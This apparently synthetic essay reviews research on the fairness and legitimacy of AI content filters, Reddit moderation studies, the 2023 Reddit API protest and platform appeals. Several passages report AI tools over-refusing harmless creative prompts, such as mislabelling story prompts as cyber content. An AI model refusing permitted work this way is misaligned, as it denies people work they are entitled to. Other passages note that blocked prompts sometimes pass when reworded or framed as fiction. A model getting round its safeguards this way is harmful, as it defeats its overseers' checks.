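# Procedural Fairness and Legitimacy of AI Content Filters among Creator Communities

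## Content filters, creators and what makes a rule legitimate

A content filter is any automated system that stops an AI tool from producing certain material. Most commercial services that generate text, images, video or conversation with fictional characters use one. People who use these services to make things such as stories, game art, roleplay characters or modified image models encounter the filter as a refusal, an error message or a result that never appears. Many of them form creator communities on forums and chat servers, where they share their work and discuss the tools. These communities accept some restrictions with little complaint, but they protest others, work around them or leave the service.

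People may revolt against a filter because they lost something they liked or because they think the company treated them unfairly. Research on courts, police and workplaces suggests the second explanation, since people will often put up with a decision they dislike if they think the authority reached it fairly. Psychologists call the fairness people see in the process procedural justice, and distinguish it from outcome favourability, which is whether a person got the result they wanted. A company may well take something away and handle it badly on the same day, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

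### Where a restriction can act

A company can restrict a tool before anyone uses it by removing material from the model's training data. OpenAI describes this kind of filtering in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for its video generator Sora 2. A model trained on few examples of something tends to render it badly, so the user gets a poor result and no notice that a restriction exists.

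The next place for filtering is the model itself, which developers train to refuse all or part of certain requests. The company can also put classifiers around the model, which are separate programs that sort material into permitted and forbidden. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes how a current image tool does this. A language model checks the request against policy before it reaches the image generator. A second model then checks any images the user supplied and, later, the generated picture, which the user sees only if it passes. For Sora 2, the classifiers also cover video frames, audio transcripts and comments.

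Services can also suspend accounts or take down characters and models that users have uploaded. Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models for others to download, had to work out its rules for this as it went along. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), its August 2022 policy gave fairly clear guidelines for comments and discussions but submitted models and datasets to "public discussion", with no published principles for judging them. The company did not list the characteristics that could lead it to restrict content of any type until June 2023.

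Each added layer catches more violations but also increases over-blocking, the refusal of requests that policy allows. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of an earlier image generator on thousands of conversations in which hired testers had tried to get round its safeguards. With classifiers on prompts and outputs alone, 4.5% of results broke policy and the system refused 5.9% of allowed requests. Adding the chat model's own refusals cut violations to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%. These were adversarial conversations, so ordinary users probably fared better. Still, that same week OpenAI's head of model behavior explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards narrower limits. A company can loosen its written rule while over-blocking remains common.

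### Blocking a thing before it exists

Scholars of social media divide moderation into measures taken before and after publication. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) lists removal, down-ranking, warning labels and suspension among the measures taken after publication. Generation filters mostly act before it. For example, OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* describes guardrails that seek to block unsafe content "before it's made".

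This difference matters for fairness because a blocked generation leaves much less evidence than a deleted post. When a moderator deletes a post, the person who wrote it usually still has the text, other people may have seen it, and anyone can compare it with the site's rules. If a filter blocks the prompt, the only evidence is the prompt itself, because no picture was made. If it blocks the output, the picture existed only on the company's servers, and the user cannot argue that it was harmless without having seen it.

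Users often cannot tell which rule applied. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), researchers asked chatbots to repeat passages on social topics. DeepSeek's service often returned an error code with the words "Content Exists Risk" and classed the request as invalid, though its format was correct. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 sometimes refused, citing length. Naming a rule may not help if it is the wrong one. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of how well AI tools design interactive stories, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 classed four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content" and did so again on several retries. OpenAI's GPT image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Yet some refused prompts in the benchmark succeeded when the testers tried again, and others when they added that the content was fictitious.

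A creator whose prompt is blocked also has nobody to ask about the decision. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms' policies, found that only Reddit and X described appeals when discussing the moderation of AI-generated material, and neither explained how it would handle such material in particular. These policies place responsibility on the people who create and share the content, with little about the systems that generate it. They are also written for disputes over existing content, which a creator with a blocked prompt does not have.

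### Fair procedure

The theory of procedural justice began with the study of courtrooms. In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker proposed that litigants' satisfaction with a ruling depends in part on how fair they think the process was, regardless of the ruling. They distinguished process control, a party's opportunity to present evidence, from decision control, a say in the outcome.

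Thibaut and Walker's 1978 article *A Theory of Procedure* added a distinction between two kinds of dispute. In a cognitive conflict, the parties disagree about what is true. In a conflict of interest, they disagree about who should get what. Thibaut and Walker thought that a central investigator should settle cognitive conflicts and that the parties should control the evidence in conflicts of interest, where they placed all legal cases. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, tested this distinction in three experiments, in which members of the public instead saw a "whodunit" murder trial as mainly about truth. They were also readier to accept a tribunal as legitimate when its procedure suited the kind of dispute.

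Complaints about filters come in both kinds. A creator who says "My prompt does not break your rule" is making a largely factual claim, which a quick, accurate second look would settle. Accurate checking cannot settle the complaint that the rule should not exist, because that is a conflict of interest. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) found both kinds in app reviews. Of the reviews that mentioned filtering, 77% expressed frustration. Some 29% complained that harmless prompts were blocked unexpectedly and 23% complained of limits on mature or violent stories, while 6% thought the filters let too much through. App reviewers are not a representative sample of users, but both complaints are clearly common.

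Gerald Leventhal, another psychologist, proposed a longer list of criteria in 1980, which Tyler sets out in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988). By these criteria, a fair procedure treats people consistently, over time and relative to one another. It keeps out bias, reaches accurate decisions, allows bad ones to be corrected, represents the people affected and respects ordinary ethical standards. Neither this list nor Thibaut and Walker's scheme includes giving reasons. That criterion came mostly from later research on workplaces, which called it informational justice, meaning the adequacy of the explanations people receive.

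Four elements from this literature bear most directly on filters. Explanation means the company tells users what the rule is, when it has enforced the rule and why. Consistency means similar requests get similar treatment. An appeal lets a user have a particular decision reviewed and possibly reversed, which is Leventhal's correctability. Community input gives users a part in making the rules, ranging from consultation, which resembles process control, to the power to block a change, which is decision control. Leventhal wanted people's concerns "represented in all phases of the allocation process", so he would presumably have wanted them represented when rules are written as well as when they are applied.

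Katsaros, Kim and Tyler, reviewing studies of online moderation, conclude that designers can build voice, explanation and respectful treatment into automated systems, even though these features seem to conflict with a reliance on algorithms. Some of these features are easy to add. Shim and Jhaver had 2,936 Americans report a bad post through one of 54 versions of a reporting form. Showing the community guidelines made the process seem more transparent, and a text box for comments gave people a greater sense of having a voice. However, these people were reporting somebody else's post, and someone whose own work a filter has just stopped may be harder to satisfy. Better tests of that come from Reddit's volunteer-run communities and the appeal systems of large platforms.

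### How much does the outcome matter?

The psychologist Tom Tyler tested the theory outside the laboratory. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyler (2006) argues that people comply mainly because they regard the law as legitimate, and much less because they fear punishment. His 1988 paper used telephone interviews with 652 Chicago residents who had recently called the police, been stopped by them or gone to court. He compared how well favourable results and perceived fairness accounted for people's satisfaction and their views of the authorities. Fairness explained about 24% of the variation that favourability left unexplained, while favourability added only about 1% to what fairness explained.

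That seems to be strong evidence against the view that people just want to win, but there are reasons to be careful about applying it to AI tools. Tyler's fairness measure covers the fairness of the result as well as that of the process. People who got good results also tended to rate the process as fairer (the average correlation was 0.34), so the fairness ratings may include part of the effect of winning. Tyler himself notes that the data are correlational. Chicagoans also could not switch to another police force, whereas a novelist who dislikes one chatbot's limits can easily try another. A company that wants to keep its customers needs more from them than the deference a court needs from a losing party.

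Consistency may matter more to creators than it did to the people Tyler studied in Chicago. Earlier studies had ranked it at or near the top, but it counted for little there. Tyler suggests that people could not judge it because they had no way to compare a noise complaint with somebody else's speeding stop. He makes an exception for criminal defendants, who know a lot about how police and courts usually behave and use that knowledge to judge their own treatment. Creators seem more like the defendants, since they can run the same prompt twice, or post a screenshot and ask whether anyone else got through. Chicagoans who got a bad result also gave consistency more weight.

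A meta-analysis of 64 studies, whose abstract appears in *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2018), found that procedural justice, legitimacy and compliance with the law all correlate with one another, though the strength of these correlations varied widely between studies.

Legitimacy here means perceived legitimacy, which Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, treats as a psychological property of an authority that leads people to believe it is appropriate, proper and just, and so to defer to it willingly. Whether a rule is justified depends instead on the harm it prevents, the burdens it imposes and whom it protects. Hugging Face's ban on sexual content involving minors would be justified even if every user of the site resented it. People can also accept a bad rule. In Shim and Jhaver's experiment, the text box made people feel heard although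 the exercise was a simulation with no real reviewer, and a company could get the same effect from a box that nobody reads. Creators' opinions also leave out some people with a stake, such as the person whose face somebody wants to put into a fake video, who is not usually a member of the forum. Protest or quiet on a forum is therefore only weak evidence of whether a rule is right.

### Exit, voice, loyalty and evasion

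The economist Albert Hirschman, in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, asked what people do when a firm or organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain in the hope of changing things, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and so gives complaint more time to work. Hirschman noted that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, may be the first to go.

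For AI tools, exit means moving to another service or to an open-weight model, whose parameters creators can download and run on their own machines, beyond the maker's control. Voice covers forum protests, bad reviews, petitions and publicly announced cancellations. Loyalty is harder to observe, because a user who says nothing may accept the filter, may never have run into it, or may have nowhere better to go.

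Hirschman's scheme needs one addition because filters invite evasion. Users who evade a filter stay on the service but get round its restrictions, sometimes just by rewording a prompt. The benchmark testers who added that their story was fictitious had broken no rule, but someone with a forbidden request would do the same. Evasion is therefore an ambiguous sign of protest. It also gives the company very little information, because users keep subscribing and don't complain.

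### Why an accurate filter can seem arbitrary

Some of the anger arises because a filter can stop more innocent prompts than violations when few prompts break the rule. In a hypothetical example, users send a service 1,000,000 prompts, of which 0.1% break the rule. The filter catches 95% of the 1,000 violations and wrongly stops 2% of the 999,000 innocent prompts. It therefore blocks 950 violations and produces 19,980 false positives.

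| | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that break the rule | 950 | 50 |
| Innocent prompts | 19,980 | 979,020 |

The filter handles 98% of all prompts correctly, yet 19,980 of the 20,930 prompts it stops are innocent, so more than 95% of its stops are mistakes. This happens because violations are rare. If p is the share of prompts that break the rule, s the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of innocent prompts that it stops, then the share of stops that are correct is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)). When p is tiny, f(1 − p) is much larger than sp. For even half the stops to be correct, the filter would have to stop fewer than one innocent prompt in a thousand. If 5% of prompts broke the rule, the same filter would be wrong in only about 29% of its stops.

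The company and the creator look at different rows of this table. A safety team wants to know how many violations got through, and published tests often measure that. The Images 2.5 system card reports a test in which OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With one version of the model, about 1.1% of those prompts ended in a violating image that the user would have seen. Because the test included no innocent requests, it doesn't measure how often the filter blocks them. A creator who keeps to the rules is affected only by the row for permitted requests. If the filter wrongly blocks 2% of permitted prompts and the errors fall at random, someone who sends 50 in an evening has about a 64% chance of being blocked at least once.

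False positives almost certainly do not fall at random. Filters go wrong where innocent material resembles forbidden material, as in horror, war stories, crime fiction or a map of a mental hospital. Suppose that such work makes up a tenth of the innocent prompts in the example and draws nine tenths of the false positives. Its makers would then lose 18% of their prompts, while everyone else would lose about 0.2%. The first group could accurately describe the filter as unusable, and the second could just as accurately describe it as a nuisance they had hardly noticed.

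Explanations and appeals are both awkward under these conditions. If the service named the rule each stopped prompt had supposedly broken, more than 95% of the notices would be wrong, and a false accusation may well annoy people more than a bare error code. An appeal could correct the mistake, but the company would have 20,930 stopped prompts to review, and a creator who wants a picture now can reword the prompt in a few seconds.

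## Reddit: removal explanations, posted rules and the 2023 protest

Reddit is a discussion site with more than 100,000 active communities, called subreddits, which moderate themselves. They differ in whether they explain removals and whether they display a list of rules. Because much of this happens in public, researchers have been able to study whether explanations and clear rules change how people react to a removal. Most of their evidence concerns posts that people wrote and moderators then took down, so only some of it applies to a filter that blocks content before it is created.

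### Who decides on Reddit

Reddit sets a sitewide content policy and a code of conduct for moderators, and its employees, known as admins, enforce both. Within each subreddit, volunteer moderators write further rules, which in some communities cover AI-generated work, and remove posts that break them. They have no moderation powers outside the communities they moderate. They can also configure AutoModerator, a tool that removes or flags posts that meet certain conditions, such as a forbidden word in the title or an author with too little karma (the score users earn from other people's votes). Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) note in *Post Guidance for Online Communities* that the tool saves moderators work but is often too brittle to catch nuance.

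A removal can therefore come from an employee, a volunteer's judgement or a volunteer's list of keywords, and the author may not know which, or even that the post was removed. When Jhaver, Appling and colleagues studied Reddit for *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), the site did not automatically notify people of removals, and a removed post stayed visible on its author's profile.

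Volunteer moderators are closer to the people they govern than a company is, but members do not usually elect them. Matias (2019), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, describes his ethnographic study of how people talk about moderating. Moderators often called it unpaid labour when they complained to the company, and thought of it as civic participation when they justified the effort to themselves. Users who complained about moderators tended to describe them as an oligarchy.

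### Do explanations help?

In 2019, Jhaver and colleagues studied how Reddit users responded to post removals by asking how they felt and tracking what they did. For the survey, they took a random sample of new posts, waited at least three hours, and messaged the users whose posts moderators had removed. They analysed 907 replies. About 60% of respondents disagreed that the removal was fair and 24% agreed. In their written answers, 37% said they did not understand the reason. Some 42% had not noticed the removal until the researchers messaged them.

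About 40% of respondents said they had received an explanation, and these respondents were more likely to call the removal fair. Receiving an explanation was much more strongly associated with perceived fairness (standardised coefficient 0.38) than with willingness to post again (0.09). Explanations that gave people new information were associated with higher fairness ratings. It made no detectable difference whether a bot or a human seemed to have written them, or whether they came as a public comment or a private message.

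The paper's abstract associates reading the guidelines with seeing a removal as fair, but in its regression, people who had read the rules before posting were less likely to think the removal fair (−0.31), although those who found the rules clear were more likely to (0.17). The written answers suggest that reading the rules may have lowered perceived fairness because some people had checked them, believed they had complied and lost the post anyway. Others pointed to similar posts that moderators had left up. AI services may well face the same problem, since a creator who has studied the content policy is better placed to recognise a false positive.

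The survey also suggests that explanations have a limited effect on how fair people find a removal. Three other factors (how long the author had spent on the post, whether they had expected the removal and whether they had noticed it) together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in fairness ratings. People who had suspected that moderators would remove the post were more accepting, and people who had spent longer writing it were less so. If the same holds for AI tools, users should mind a filter less when it blocks a one-line prompt than when it interrupts a long-running story.

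Only 8.2% of the people contacted for the survey replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) avoided that problem by using a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and linking removal explanations to what the posters did next. People who received an explanation had fewer posts removed later, but they also posted less. This could mean that they learned the rules and took more care, or that some of them were discouraged. The survey found that people who got explanations were slightly more willing to post again, but it measured intentions a few hours after the removal, so the posting records are the better guide to behaviour.

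Neither study can show that the explanations caused the differences, because moderators decide when to explain. They may explain more readily when the rule is simple or when the author seems to have made an honest mistake, and a community that explains removals may be better run in other ways. The same caution applies to a newer study of about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu, summarised in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026). After a removal, people tended to break fewer rules and to write posts that received more upvotes, and the association was stronger when they had received an explanation or guidelines.

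Explanations on Reddit are often public, so they may also affect people who see them. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, studied this using 85.5 million posts from r/AskReddit and r/science, two of the largest communities. In each, they identified about 4,800 people who had commented in a thread where moderators posted a removal explanation during June 2022, and compared them with similar users who had not. The bystanders went on to post more, and the share of their activity made up of comments was about 20 percentage points higher. Moderators removed their posts at the same rate as before.

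The estimated increase in posting is probably too high. The researchers could not see who had read an explanation, so they counted everyone who commented in the thread, including people who may have left before the explanation appeared. Bystanders also had to be active in June, whereas the comparison group only had to have posted at some point in the preceding months, so some of that group may already have stopped posting.

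### Rules that people see before they post

In 2016 Matias ran an experiment on posted rules with the moderators of r/science, which then had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteers reviewing comments. For 29 days, his software placed a message at the top of some discussions and not others. The message listed what moderators would remove (jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice) and added, "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." The moderators altered their own page so they could not see which discussions carried the message. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers.

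Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* reports that, without a message stating the rules, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with them. Posting the message raised that chance by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average. The extra comments can add to moderators' workload. If 100 comments become 170 and compliance rises from 52.5% to about 61%, the comments that comply nearly double, from about 52 to 103, but those that moderators have to remove also rise, from about 48 to 67. Matias notes that total removals may have gone up. He could not tell whether the message made people behave better or attracted people who would have behaved well anyway.

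A reminder alone may not be enough to change behaviour. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of several messages before they used an imitation newsfeed. Some messages described social norms and others encouraged empathy or reflection. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. The r/science message, by contrast, told people in a real community what its moderators would remove.

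Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, collected 67,545 rules from 5,225 subreddits over more than five years and compared them with what members wrote about how their communities were run. Members' comments became more positive as soon as a community added a rule, but the improvement typically faded after about six months. Communities also viewed their governance more favourably when the rules described what people should do, although prohibitions were more common. An AI company could apply this by stating in its refusal notices what the tool will make as well as what it won't.

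Reddit's closest equivalent to a generation filter is Post Guidance, which checks a post while the user is drafting it. Moderators write the conditions, such as that a title in r/AskReddit must end with a question mark. If the draft fails, the user sees a message, and Reddit can block the post until the user fixes it. Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors, some of whom worked at Reddit, randomly assigned 97,616 users in 33 participating subreddits to have the feature or not.

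Users who had the feature started 5.7% fewer posts and submitted 13% fewer, but the number of posts still up after 72 hours rose by 5.8%. AutoModerator removed 35% fewer of their posts, while removals by human moderators did not change significantly. Posts written with the feature attracted about 29% more comments. Users with the feature were slightly less active in the community overall, though that difference could be due to chance.

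Horta Ribeiro and colleagues assigned users at random, so their experiment is good evidence that a block can do more good than harm when it comes early, identifies the fault and lets the author keep the work. An AI service that checks prompts could meet all three conditions, but this would be much harder for one that blocks a finished picture the user never sees.

The rules were also unusually easy to explain. Titles had to end with a question mark, for example, and a poster who added one to pass the check had done what the moderators wanted. But when a creator rewords a prompt until an AI filter accepts it, the resulting image may be as objectionable as the first would have been. Telling people exactly what triggered a block therefore helps evaders as well as honest users, which gives AI companies a reason to be vague that r/AskReddit's moderators mostly do not have. This fits the finding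 that the feature had no significant effect on removals by human moderators, who tend to handle the cases that need judgement.

### Bots, volunteers and companies

Evidence from Reddit suggests that people accept explanations from automated systems as well as from other people, which is important for AI filters because they are automated. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million removal messages from 2021 to 2025 and classed the senders by username as bots, shared moderator-team accounts or personal accounts. They then estimated how likely each recipient was to have withdrawn (posted far less than before), resisted (had an unusually high share of later posts removed) or complied (done neither).

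On a scale from 0 to 1, the average compliance score was 0.078 higher after a bot's message than after one from a team account, and 0.045 higher than after one from a personal account. Withdrawal was lowest after bot messages and highest after team messages. Zhou and her co-authors suggest that people see a bot as applying a rule without judging them, while an anonymous team account makes an appeal feel hopeless. This explanation is a guess, because the data cover people's behaviour and not their feelings.

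The mix of cases may also explain part of the gap. About 55% of the bots' messages concerned issues such as an account being too new or having too little karma, compared with 15% to 18% of messages from the other accounts. Users have little reason to resent having to wait a week before posting. But bots also did better within each type of violation, with the largest difference for harmful or illegal content, so the mix of cases cannot explain the whole gap.

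Longer and more elaborate messages were also associated with more resistance, especially when the violation was serious, while messages that gave causal reasons were associated with less. Most users in every group had almost no repeat removals, so these patterns come from a minority of users. Zhou and colleagues studied only people who had received a message, so their results can compare kinds of explanation but cannot show that giving an explanation works better than giving none. For an AI service, a short reason is probably the safer choice, at least until someone tests this on refusals.

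Less research compares volunteer moderation with company moderation. In surveys of more than 900 users of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube, Reddit and Twitch, platforms with volunteer moderators seemed more transparent to users but no less toxic. Users of the company-moderated sites wanted the companies to take more responsibility, while Reddit and Twitch users wanted moderators and people who post to take more. Users of all the platforms seemed to feel powerless and wanted somebody to handle moderation for them rather than to take part in it, which gives some reason to doubt that they value community input for its own sake.

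In *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (Cai, Patel and colleagues, 2024), 200 American users judged invented cases in which a moderator on Reddit or Twitter warned or banned someone. Half of the participants saw illegal posts about terrorism and the others saw legal but abusive posts. Participants rated bans for illegal posts fairer on Twitter (4.72 out of 5) than on Reddit (4.39). For legal but abusive posts, the penalty seemed to matter more than the platform. Warnings scored above 4.2 on both sites, whereas bans scored 3.65 on Reddit and 3.83 on Twitter. People may expect a company to deal with crime and want milder penalties for everything else.

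The experiment provides little evidence about how people react to being moderated themselves, because participants judged strangers' cases. It measured fairness and justice with one question each, and the justice question covered only whether punishment was necessary. Still, the results don't support the idea that people automatically find a volunteer's decision fairer than a company's.

Some of what works on Reddit seems to depend on other people. The message in r/science mentioned 1,200 moderators and addressed newcomers who wanted to join a conversation. Somebody using an image generator alone has no group to fit into, although a creator who shares work on the service's own forum might. The bystander effect, if it is real, requires an audience, and a blocked prompt normally has none. A known moderator can also answer questions, though survey respondents who had written to moderators sometimes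 got a curt reply or learned nothing.

### The 2023 protest

All of these studies concern decisions inside a community. In April 2023 Reddit bypassed its communities and announced that it would charge for access to its application programming interface (API), which other software uses to read from and write to the site. Reddit's chief executive said the main reason was that developers of large language models had been training on Reddit comments for free. But the API also served independent mobile apps such as Apollo, which had about 900,000 daily users and features that the official app lacked. From July 1, heavy users of the API would pay $0.24 per 1,000 requests, which was more than the apps could afford. The new terms would also restrict access to mature content through the API.

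Moderators had no formal say in the policy, since their authority covers only their own subreddits. Many protested by closing their communities to the public from June 12. At their peak, the protests were large enough to crash the site. Management kept the policy and cut off the apps on July 1. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened to the apps' users.

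Reddit does not record publicly which app people use, so the researchers took 9,125 people who had posted in the forums of six alternative apps and followed their activity from January to November 2023. On an average day, 3,263 of them were active between February and May and 2,548 between August and November, a fall of 22%. Departures clustered around the shutdown, and 331 people made their last comment on June 30, compared with about six on a normal day. The group's comments fell by only 16%, so the people who left had probably written less than average, or those who stayed wrote more.

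The researchers describe the 22% as users who left permanently, but the figure is a drop in the number active each day, which would also fall if people came back less often. The sample consists of people keen enough to post in an app's forum and leaves out those who only read, so it may not represent the typical user of these apps.

Reddit as a whole was barely affected. The study found no evidence of an effect on overall activity in ten large subreddits that were popular with the app users, probably because those users were a small share of the site. Reddit had about 73 million daily users. If Apollo's 900,000 had left at the same 22% rate, the site would have lost roughly 200,000 people, or less than 0.3% of its daily users.

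Among users who had publicly said they would quit if the change went ahead, about 45% did, roughly twice the rate for the whole sample. More than half stayed, which Waltenberger and colleagues attribute mainly to what they would have lost by switching. Users who moved to another platform had to give up Reddit's communities, whereas those who stayed had to download the official app and perhaps lose some bookmarks and settings. In Hirschman's terms, the protesters had plenty of opportunity for voice but no good option for exit.

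It is harder to say how much of the protest was about losing the apps and how much was about the company's behavior. Many users thought the decision broke with Reddit's tradition as a fairly open and participatory site, which is partly a complaint about process. Waltenberger et al. think that incitement by moderators, who had their own reasons to oppose the change, probably contributed more to the discontent than the change itself. But they did not measure motives, and moderators may have expressed a grievance that users already had.

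A comparison with earlier bans gives weak evidence that anger about the process added to departures. Earlier studies found that about 15% of affected users left Reddit after it banned a group of communities in 2020, and that about 20% of accounts went inactive after bans in 2015. The app users' activity fell by at least as much, even though they had lost only a way of reaching their communities and not the communities themselves. The difference in samples could also explain the size of the drop, because people who post in an app's forum care about the app more than most.

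Reddit's success in holding out against the 2023 protest may not carry over to AI companies. Reddit's users stayed largely because the people they talked to were there, and no individual could take a subreddit elsewhere. Someone who writes alone with a chatbot has no such tie, so creators of that kind who protest should be much more likely to leave. Protesters should behave more like Reddit's on services where users have built up characters, followers or shared models that they cannot easily take with them.

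## Appeals, human reviewers and outcomes on company-run platforms

Facebook, TikTok and Twitter (now X) leave most moderation to employees, contractors and software, and a user who objects can usually do little except appeal to the same company. Someone using an AI tool is in a position more like this than like anything on Reddit. In research on these platforms, people who feel the company treated them fairly break slightly fewer rules afterwards. But in experiments that vary the procedure, the procedure usually matters less than whether people agree with the decision.

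### The Twitter survey

The best evidence on process comes from *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022). The researchers worked with Twitter to survey users in mainly English-speaking countries whose tweets had broken its rules on hateful conduct, abuse or the promotion of suicide and self-harm in the past 30 days. Twitter had locked these users out of their accounts until they acknowledged the violation and deleted the tweet. It showed the survey invitation to 186,405 accounts, of which 10,487 (5.6%) started the survey and 6,385 finished it. The researchers then matched the answers to Twitter's records of each person's violations over the previous six months and the following 90 days.

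The survey asked people how much they agreed that "The process Twitter used to ask me to remove my Tweet was fair" and whether they agreed with the decision. It also asked them to respond to seven statements about how Twitter had handled the case, which covered whether it had explained itself, considered their point of view, treated everyone the same and shown them respect.

Within 90 days, 22% of respondents had broken the rules again. People who thought the process was fair were less likely to do so, but the association was very weak. The standardised coefficient, for which 0 means no relationship, is −0.05 in the paper's text and −0.07 in its diagram. Past violations predicted new ones somewhat better (0.13). The whole model explained about 3% of the variation in reoffending.

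Katsaros and his co-authors conclude that process matters more than outcome, because the seven statements about process together had a stronger association with overall fairness (0.52) than agreement with the decision did (0.35). That conclusion is reasonable for what people call fair but much less convincing for behaviour, because in their model both factors are related to reoffending only through overall fairness. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives about −0.036 for the process statements and −0.025 for agreement, a difference with little practical importance.

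Of the seven statements, the one about respect had the strongest correlation with overall fairness (0.64), ahead of understanding the reason (0.61). Having an opportunity to give one's own side had the weakest (0.42). The result for respect is odd, since nobody from Twitter had spoken to these people. The researchers suggest that the silence may have felt disrespectful. Another possibility is that people who were annoyed with Twitter gave it low ratings on every question, which would inflate the correlations between the process statements and overall fairness.

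The researchers acknowledge that a survey like this can't establish that fair treatment caused the better behaviour. Someone who already shared Twitter's norms would be more likely both to accept the removal and to avoid breaking the rules again. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019), which links signs of perceived fairness in blocked users' messages to whether they reoffended, has the same problem. Some of those users may not have deserved the block, and so were never likely to reoffend. Most of the patterns held when the researchers compared users of similar age and activity, but that does not remove the problem.

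Two gaps in the data matter particularly for AI tools. The survey missed people who left Twitter after the removal, because they never saw the invitation. The researchers also had records of violations but not of how much people tweeted, and someone who tweets less will probably break fewer rules. An AI company that counts how often its filter stops each user could not tell from that count alone whether a drop meant the user was following the rules more closely or using the tool less.

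The survey results are one good reason to explain rules. Of the respondents, 32.8% said they had thought the tweet was appropriate, and only 1.6% said they had wanted to harm someone. A quarter either thought Twitter had no rules about behaviour or were unsure, even though it had notified every respondent of a violation within the past month.

### When an appeal cannot succeed

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against unfavourable moderation decisions in a large online experiment. None of them made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none gave people a greater feeling of control. These results are unexpected if being heard matters in itself, because an appeal should then make a decision seem fairer even to people who lose.

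This is a serious problem for the view that voice matters in itself, but the experiment was fairly narrow. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) point out in *AppealMod* that the scenarios were hypothetical and the appeal could not change the result. Thibaut and Walker, who thought people valued a hearing because it let them influence the result, would not have expected such an appeal to help. Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind later argued that people also value a hearing as a sign that the authority respects them as members of the group. That theory does predict a benefit, but the experiment found none. A real appeal that people sometimes win might do better.

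Participants' appeals suggest another explanation. Many disputed the particular decision, but some objected to the purpose of moderating content, to automation or to the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer who checks one post against one rule cannot settle those objections, or a creator's complaint that the rule itself is wrong.

The evidence that people are more satisfied with controls that do nothing has weakened, which matters for any company considering an appeal button for appearance's sake. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, reported that settings for controlling a news feed improved satisfaction whether or not they worked. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 people browse a Twitter feed with a working setting, a fake one or none. The fake setting had a much smaller effect than the original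 research had reported.

Appeals on company-run platforms can give users little real recourse. Are's *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* studied people, including activists, sex educators and sex workers, who had tried to recover content or accounts through the automated appeals on Instagram and TikTok, and found worrying loopholes in both systems. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* reports that Meta's automated systems permanently disable many ordinary accounts, and that the owners get little explanation and generally no direct access to a human reviewer.

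*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports on nine small design workshops with people from communities that moderation had harmed, including artists. Platforms often take down artists' accounts over nudity that the platforms' own policies allow in artwork, and some artists have said that they now censor themselves to protect their accounts. The workshop participants wanted people like themselves represented in the process, clearer communication and some compassion, ideas that go well beyond a better appeal form. Fewer than 40 people took part, so the workshops suggest what users might want but not how many want it.

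### Experts, algorithms and juries

Creators often ask for a human to review a blocked request, so it matters whether people regard human decisions as more legitimate than automated ones. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested how both the decision-maker and the outcome affect perceived legitimacy. They chose nine Facebook posts that people disagreed about removing and showed four of them to each of 93 American Facebook users. Each post came with a randomly chosen outcome (taken down or left up) and a statement that the decision came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants answered five questions about trust, impartiality and whether this decision-maker should have the job, and their answers added up to a legitimacy score with a 20-point range.

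Expert panels scored about 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. The other differences, including the one between algorithms and human contractors, could have been due to chance. Agreement with the decision had a much larger effect. Each step on a five-point agreement scale added almost 1.9 points, and moving from one end to the other added about 7.4. Replacing an algorithm with an expert panel therefore raised scores about as much as a one-step increase in agreement.

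The comparison is slightly unfair to process, because Pan and her co-authors compared a complete reversal of the outcome with a change in the description of who had decided. Participants read only a brief description of the decision-maker, had no hearing or chance to appeal, and, when a post was removed, saw only a brief note of the category it had violated. One of the five questions in the legitimacy score also asked whether participants were satisfied with how the decision-maker had handled the case, so the score partly reflects agreement with the outcome, although each question analysed separately gave consistent results.

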